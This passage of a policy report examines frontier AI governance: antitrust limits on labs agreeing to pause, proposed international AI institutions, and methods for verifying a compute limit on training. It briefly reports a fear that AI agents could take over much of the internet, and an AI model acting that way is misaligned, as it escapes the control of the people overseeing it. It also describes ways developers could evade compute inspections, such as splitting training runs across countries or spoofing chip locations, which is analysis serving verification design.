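| General guidance | The Justice Department and FTC | Shows what the agencies are unlikely to challenge | States and private plaintiffs can still sue |
| Business review letter | The Justice Department, at a company's request | States its present intentions about one plan | It can change its mind or decline to answer |
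| Defense Production Act agreement | The president | Gives companies a legal defense for approved actions | Must serve national defense |
| Binding rule | The government | Makes a private agreement unnecessary | Officials must choose the limit |

The Law Reform Institute has drafted a narrow exemption for exchanging information or assistance to reduce the risks of frontier models. It would clearly help labs share test results, but it doesn't mention agreements to stop training. Felstead suggests amending the research act to permit pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review.

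Guidance would be quicker. From 2000 to 2024, the agencies had guidelines with "safety zones" for collaborations they considered very unlikely to harm competition. A research collaboration could qualify if at least three other independent efforts remained. If two of today's five American frontier developers worked together, the other three might satisfy that condition. If all five joined, the three independent efforts would have to come from foreign rivals. A slowdown needs nearly every developer to take part, so such safety zones would be least useful for the agreements that could slow the race most. The old safety zones also never covered agreements that were illegal per se.

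A binding rule avoids the antitrust problem, but informal government approval does not. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies would have gained no immunity even if officials had known of their scheme and tacitly approved it. A voluntary pact such as the White House accord therefore wouldn't by itself protect companies that used its meetings to agree on a pause.

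### The labs' request in September 2026

In the September essay, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The government could mediate between the labs or, as CBS News reports, "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI disagreed that its current talks needed a waiver. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

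The reaction in Washington was mostly unfavorable. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving a personal opinion, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's antitrust work, was more open. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that he offered to meet any frontier lab but said none had asked, and that the administration was considering updating the cybersecurity guidance.

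*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October 7, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. That goes much further than a waiver for conversations. A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff is closer to Amodei's original request. It would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. Asianet Newsable reported in September that lawmakers had added the proposal to the annual defense bill. As described there, it does not cover a slowdown.

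### Whether an exemption would shelter a cartel

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) explains how a company could profit from rules that bind it too. Anthropic accepts embedded evaluators and asks governments to impose them on its competitors. If the evaluators cost its competitors more than they cost Anthropic, Anthropic gains an advantage.

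A company can profit from a rule that is also necessary, so these motives don't show that the danger isn't real. But they are a good reason not to let the companies write the exemption themselves. The German carmakers' case also shows that companies allowed to discuss safety may agree to do no more than the minimum.

Others think existing law already leaves enough room for developers to cooperate on safety. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption, Mondaq reports. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One objected to relying only on existing principles as the survey described them, because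 that would invite officials and perhaps courts to excuse harm to competition on safety grounds, and the engineers' case arguably forbids excusing it on those grounds. This expert preferred guidance, which is easier to amend or withdraw than a statute. Another wanted the government to regulate frontier AI directly, because the major developers had shown they lacked the right incentives.

Kanter's argument is convincing for sharing test results but much less convincing for a joint pause. Kanter also says that companies "do not need to coordinate" to make safe products, but in Gan's model they need a common limit to escape the race. Someone who accepts Gan's model but distrusts the companies could therefore oppose an exemption and support a binding rule.

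According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also regards regulation as the most effective way to slow frontier AI development, but argues that companies should first set standards together because laws take time. This argument is strongest if, as Amodei fears, AI agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. Congress could exempt such agreements for a year or until a binding rule took effect. Without the one-year limit, companies that preferred their own agreement to regulation would have a reason to delay the rule that would end the exemption.

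## One world body, a club of states, or many overlapping institutions

A binding American rule would still leave developers in other countries free to carry on. To reach them, governments need some kind of international institution, which could take three main forms:

- **Central agency:** a single body has authority over a subject, and every state can join.
- **Club:** a group of states admits only those that meet its conditions, and gives them something that outsiders can't get.
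- **Regime complex:** several institutions with overlapping members deal with the same subject, and none has authority over the others.

Real institutions often mix these forms. The World Trade Organization (WTO) is close to a central agency for trade, but a country must negotiate to join, as it would with a club.

A world with several powers doesn't necessarily need several institutions. The United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) from its start in 1957, while they were building nuclear arsenals against each other. Rivalry limits what states will agree to, but the best form for an institution also depends on what it has to do.

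### Polycentric governance and fragmentation

Supporters of having many institutions often cite Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. Ostrom studied how people look after shared resources, beginning with groundwater near Los Angeles. By the 1940s, cities and companies there were pumping so much water that seawater was seeping into the basin. They formed an association to share information, and a court fixed how much each could pump. A watermaster measured the pumping, and a new public district charged for it and used the money to refill the basin. No single body ran the whole system, and each relied on the others' work.

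This is an example of polycentric governance. Ostrom argued that it lets people start work at several levels without waiting for a global agreement, then compare policies and copy what works.

Fragmentation is a looser idea. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) defines it as a patchwork of institutions on one subject that differ in scope, membership and often rules. Institutions in a patchwork may ignore or even undermine one another. For example, the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged companies to switch to hydrofluorocarbons. These are potent greenhouse gases, so progress on ozone made climate change worse. Governments didn't agree to phase them down under the protocol until 2016.

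A regime complex can be polycentric or merely fragmented. Suppose one country's testing institute finds that a model can help design a dangerous virus. In a polycentric system, regulators elsewhere would soon hear about the finding and restrict the model, whereas in a fragmented one they might go on approving it.

The water users had two advantages that AI governance lacks. Anyone who pumped too much had to answer to a California court, and no court has that kind of power over the United States and China. The water users could also learn from a failed policy and try another, whereas a failed experiment with the most dangerous AI might be irreversible.

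### What earlier institutions suggest

Cihon and colleagues looked at the history of trade, environmental and other agreements to see when one central body helps. Such a body can be powerful. For example, negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with WTO rules. A central body is also easier to take part in. A small country with two AI experts could follow the work of one agency, but not of ten that meet in different cities.

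But central bodies are slow to create. Nineteen countries needed eight months in 1947 to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the round of trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on a 38% cut, about five times as long as the whole takeoff in Gan's model. A central body can also be brittle, because companies or states that want to capture it have only one target, and if it fails, everything it covers fails too. Even a useless agency can do harm if its existence stops governments from building a better one. Cihon and colleagues therefore warn that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation.

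Broad membership tends to weaken the rules. Negotiators gave the Paris climate agreement few legal obligations so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval, and the United States has since left it twice.

States and campaigners can also "forum shop", taking an issue to whichever institution suits them. Rich countries moved intellectual property talks away from a UN trade body that favored poorer countries, and eventually to the WTO. Campaigners against landmines left deadlocked UN talks and won a ban in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. An AI treaty without those three states would cover almost no frontier AI development.

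The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) expects many institutions rather than one, and gives three reasons why they would suit AI. Different institutions can work on different problems at the same time. Each can choose its own members, so a scientific body might include every country while a military agreement included only a few. And they can begin with voluntary standards instead of waiting years for a treaty. Carnegie's model is climate policy, where treaties, scientific panels, development banks and networks of cities all have a role.

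Carnegie also recognizes that a regime complex can leave gaps, duplicate work and make forum shopping easier. It cites cyberspace as a warning, because disagreement among the major powers has left cyberspace governance extremely fragmented. Carnegie's argument is partly a prediction that states won't agree on anything more centralized, which could be true even if a central agency would work better.

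### Checking a training limit

To compare the three forms, suppose states agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Someone has to find every data center that could exceed the limit, measure what it does, decide whether a breach has occurred, and respond.

Measurement could fail in a regime complex. Suppose a developer splits one training run among three countries with separate inspectorates, using 4 × 10²⁵ operations in each. All three inspectorates would correctly report that the developer was below the limit, although the total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ exceeded it. The inspectorates might also count differently. If one counted only pretraining and another included reinforcement learning, developers would move to the more lenient one. To prevent both problems, the inspectorates would need a common definition of what to count and a shared register, and someone would have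 to add up their figures.

Several institutions are more likely than one to find a hidden data center. If an agency's inspectors have a 60% chance of finding it and a rival state's spies independently have the same chance, there is an 84% chance that at least one of them will succeed. But letting each decide alone that a breach had occurred would be dangerous, because every extra judge could raise a false alarm.

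A club of states could start sooner than a world body, and it could refuse to sell chips to states that broke the training limit. But it could inspect only its members. If China stayed outside, the members could verify one another's compliance, but their closest rival would remain free to train any system it wanted.

Carnegie's three reasons are therefore weak for this task. Dividing up the work makes it harder to get a single total, selective membership leaves out states that could break the limit, and a voluntary standard doesn't give inspectors access. The task needs one body that counts and judges, using several independent sources of information, with both the United States and China as members. Several institutions can still provide scientific advice and help for poorer countries, because that work doesn't require them to agree on a single number.

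Most proposals for a central agency have it report what it finds and leave punishment to its members, who might resort to sabotage if nothing else worked. A central agency therefore doesn't need its own army. An agency that could halt American and Chinese developers by force would be close to Bostrom's singleton.

### Proposed institutions

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, divide the work among four institutions:

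- A **Commission on Frontier AI** would bring experts together to assess the benefits and risks, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate.
- An **Advanced AI Governance Organization** would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check that they did.
- A **Frontier AI Collaborative** would buy or build advanced AI and make it available to countries that the market serves badly.
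- An **AI Safety Project** would give leading researchers the computers and models they need for safety work.

The commission would have much less research to draw on than the IPCC, whose recent assessment cited 14,000 papers. The collaborative might spread dangerous technology along with useful technology. The safety project could take researchers away from companies where they might do more good, and those companies might not give it their best models. Only the governance organization could check compliance with a training limit.

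In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a body that would certify jurisdictions rather than companies. It would check whether a country's AI regulator met international standards, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how countries oversee their airlines. This is less intrusive than inspecting companies directly, because foreign inspectors don't need to enter their data centers. It works well if the danger is a careless company in a country that means to regulate it. But a government that wants to break the rules itself may still pass the audit by keeping its paperwork in order. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so it would not apply to a secret military project.

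*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes four institutions that support one another. National regulators would oversee frontier training. An international agency would set common standards, monitor companies and data centers directly, and help members share the benefits. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell the most advanced chips only to states whose rules the agency had certified. The United States, its allies and leading companies would build frontier AI in a joint project. Belfield modeled the chip agreement on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that don't accept IAEA safeguards.

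Sam Altman's proposal is the least detailed. In a July 2026 Financial Times essay, he called for a US-led forum that would set standards, analyze risks impartially and make AI available to the countries and companies that followed its rules. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes enforcement as the open question.

| Design | Who joins | Why they would stay | How it finds cheating |
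|---|---|---|---|
| Governance organization (Ho and colleagues) | Perhaps frontier states first, ideally all | Help with regulation, and possibly access to AI or computing power | Anything from self-reporting to data center inspections |
| Certified jurisdictions (Trager and colleagues) | States with their own AI regulators | Members could refuse to trade AI products and chips with uncertified states | Reviews of national rules and enforcement |
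| Agency and chip agreement (Belfield) | US allies first, probably without China | Access to the newest chips | Chip register, audits and remote checks, with inspections later |
| US-led forum (Altman) | Countries and companies that accept its rules | Access to American AI | Not yet decided |

### Why states would join and stay

A state that joins early may want to leave once the rules become a burden. Belfield argues that a state that left would soon fall behind, because advanced chips go out of date within a few years. The threat of losing access to new chips is credible because many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, nearly all of them in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The agreement would not affect most electronics, since fewer than one in 400,000 chips is an AI chip at this level.

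China shows the limits of this threat. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, but Chinese models have stayed close behind American ones. A state that left the agreement could use China's open-weight models, so it might fall half a year behind rather than lose all access to advanced AI. That could be a serious loss during a rapid takeoff, but it might not be enough to change a government's policy today.

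The same competition weakens Altman's offer. Access to American models is worth less if a country can download a Chinese one, or if Washington might withdraw that access without warning. The companies discussed the forum with G7 leaders in June, just after the Trump administration had shut off foreign access to Anthropic's two best models. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* quotes OpenAI's Chris Lehane as hoping that common standards would help ensure "ongoing and continued access". The shutoff gave American allies reason both to want such a guarantee and to distrust it.

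According to Semafor, Lehane spoke of a forum for "democratic countries", and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared it to the Financial Stability Board, which he used to chair. That board coordinates financial regulation but can't legally force countries to follow its standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the companies' offer only if governments and civil society also help write the standards, because otherwise the labs would be writing their own rules. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) presents American state and federal rules as the groundwork for a US-led global framework, which suggests that other members might have little say in its content.

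States can also pressure outsiders through trade. Ho and colleagues suggest that countries could refuse AI imports from states the organization had not certified, as they can already refuse flights from countries that don't meet ICAO's standards. This would work best against a country that earned a lot from exporting AI, and would do little against one that wanted AI mainly for its military.

Belfield's joint project would give allies a different reason to stay, since they would share the costs and the resulting AI. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter program, which the United States led and several allies helped pay for. An allied project is, in Belfield's judgment, better than a private or national one on five of seven criteria, including safety and peacefulness, but the least feasible of the three. The F-35 program is notorious for delays and cost overruns. The project could also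 undermine the agency meant to inspect it. If the same governments owned the leading AI project, controlled the chips and wrote the safety standards, other states would have good reason to doubt that the inspectors treated everyone alike.

### How inspectors would find cheating

Belfield would start with a register of advanced chips, each with its own identity number. Reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, would be enough to start it. Inspectors could then check that randomly chosen chips were in their registered locations. If the register listed ten million chips and smugglers had diverted 10,000 of them, an inspector who asked to see 3,000 chips at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

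A computer could also check where a chip is by sending it a coded question and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. A chip 500 kilometers away can reply in about 5 milliseconds, but one 8,000 kilometers away needs at least 80. A smuggled chip could delay its reply to seem farther away, but it couldn't reply faster than the signal can travel.

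Other checks would show how owners use the chips. Inspectors could test whether a chip was busy without learning what it was computing, and visit data centers to check for tampering. Future chips might stop working without regular approval, or be unable to start a large training run until several governments had agreed. Requiring that agreement would give each of those governments a veto over other countries' AI, which is far more power than an inspector needs.

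These methods can't find unregistered chips. China's Huawei makes its own chips, and a state planning to cheat would avoid the register if it could. The methods also assume that dangerous models need enormous computing power. Belfield acknowledges that major improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for the whole package. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would have been legal under the limit in the example, which suggests this is already happening.

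### What exists in December 2026

AI governance has no central agency. Several new institutions and older ones cover parts of it, so the world already has a regime complex.

| Institution | Who belongs | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Independent experts | What to conclude in its reports |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN members | Nothing binding |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding signatories, with membership open to all states | Its own budget, members, projects and shared guidelines |
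| Pax Silica | The United States and partner countries | Joint plans for supply chains, which each government carries out itself |

The UN General Assembly set up the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025. The dialogue held its first session in Geneva in July 2026 and drew on the panel's first report, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The two bodies resemble the commission that Ho and colleagues proposed. They could help governments agree on the facts, but they can't issue binding orders. The UN Security Council can bind every member, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. In September the council heard from Altman, Amodei and Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel. Mediafax's *Sam Altman avertizează la ONU asupra riscurilor AI* reports that Amodei asked the council to support a ban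 on using AI to make biological weapons and better ways to evaluate and verify AI systems.

China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the launch and said of AI that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

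The agreement is mainly meant to help countries obtain and use civilian AI. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, lists its functions, including matching supply with demand, training people, aligning technical standards and encouraging open-source AI. The list doesn't include inspections or limits on training AI models. A council decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. If all 29 founders joined, the quorum would be 20, and 14 votes would be enough if only 20 members attended and all of them voted. But the organization can start work with only three members, and two of them could then make decisions. Magliveras warns that this would be little more than a bilateral arrangement. Any member can leave with a year's notice.

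Magliveras thinks the organization could still write binding principles that later shape the UN's work. That would make it important even without inspectors, especially for countries in Asia and Africa that have had little influence over Western rules. For now, it offers members technology and asks little in return. That should help attract them, but it is a poor way to restrain developers.

Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025, is closer to a club. Its members are countries that matter to the supply of chips, minerals and energy, including some that Belfield's chip agreement would need. The think tank Chatham House describes it as a coalition based on supply-chain security and economic advantage rather than shared democratic values. Members could use their position to demand safety rules from buyers, but the coalition's purpose so far is to secure the supply of chips,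 and a chip agreement would require them to turn some customers away.

None of these institutions can inspect a data center. The British and American testing institutes did more to check a frontier model when they examined Kimi K3 than the new world bodies can yet do, but they could do so only because Moonshot had published the weights. Cihon and colleagues suggest watching whether separate institutions contradict one another, work together and fill gaps. By that test, the regime complex is more fragmented than polycentric, because the gap in inspections remains and the Chinese and American groups are building separate networks of suppliers and customers.

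### Why the United States and China resist enforceable terms

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a March 2026 Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, explains why neither the United States nor China wants an agreement that others can enforce. The United States is home to most of the leading AI companies and can regulate them itself, so it sees no reason to let foreigners do it. China can't accept inspectors who would see confidential model weights and training methods. Both countries also hope for a strategic advantage that no rival could match, and fear that the other will get it first.

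Chatham House adds that international bodies lack both the expertise and the power to enforce AI rules, and that governments can't agree on the evidence. It concludes that serious cooperation may come only after a crisis. The July break-in at Hugging Face was a small test of this. It helped bring about a petition, two company pauses and a voluntary American accord, but no international limit. A larger crisis might do more, but it could come too late or lead each side to blame the other. Ho and colleagues point out that governments may need to act on some dangers before they appear.

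The American position has changed a little since March, when Chatham House wrote that Washington preferred to shield the industry from any regulation. The government has since blocked foreign access to some models and asked companies to submit others for review, but it still doesn't want to slow down. Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* reports that in September President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown because "whoever wins AI, wins".

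Others see more room for cooperation. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) argues that the major powers are beginning to agree about the most catastrophic dangers, even as their technologies and standards split into rival blocs. Agreeing about a danger can make it easier to sign a pact, but it doesn't show either side that the other is complying. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, argues that the focus on the two powers hides a growing network of forums in which countries use AI to solve shared problems without adopting the same regulations. These forums are encouraging for Ostrom's approach and could do a lot for health or farming, but they can't replace an agreement between the two states capable of breaking a training limit.

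Better technology could answer part of China's objection. If inspectors need to know only where chips are and how heavily they are used, they don't have to see a model's weights. Belfield would let them check randomly chosen equipment for tampering without reading what is on it. Nobody has yet tested these methods between hostile states, and a government might still worry that inspectors were spying. AI companies have at least as much to hide as the American drug companies that, in the 1990s, opposed inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons because they feared losing trade secrets. That treaty still has no inspection system.

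The IAEA is also a less hopeful precedent than it seems, because its compulsory inspections mostly apply to countries without nuclear weapons. The five states that the NPT recognizes as nuclear powers choose which of their facilities to open. A similar AI agency might stop new countries from joining the race without slowing the two leaders. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their own arsenals through separate treaties with each other. Their agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other remote monitoring because the Soviet Union objected to inspections on its territory. The two countries first accepted regular on-site inspections of their missile bases in 1987.

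The United States and China could begin in the same way, with a treaty between the two and an international agency to cover everyone else. Satellites can find large data centers, so even before the two states trusted each other enough to allow inspections, they could agree to limit how many they build. Such a limit would be crude, and better algorithms would weaken it. To restrict training itself, each state would have to let the other, or an agency they both trusted, check what its chips were doing.
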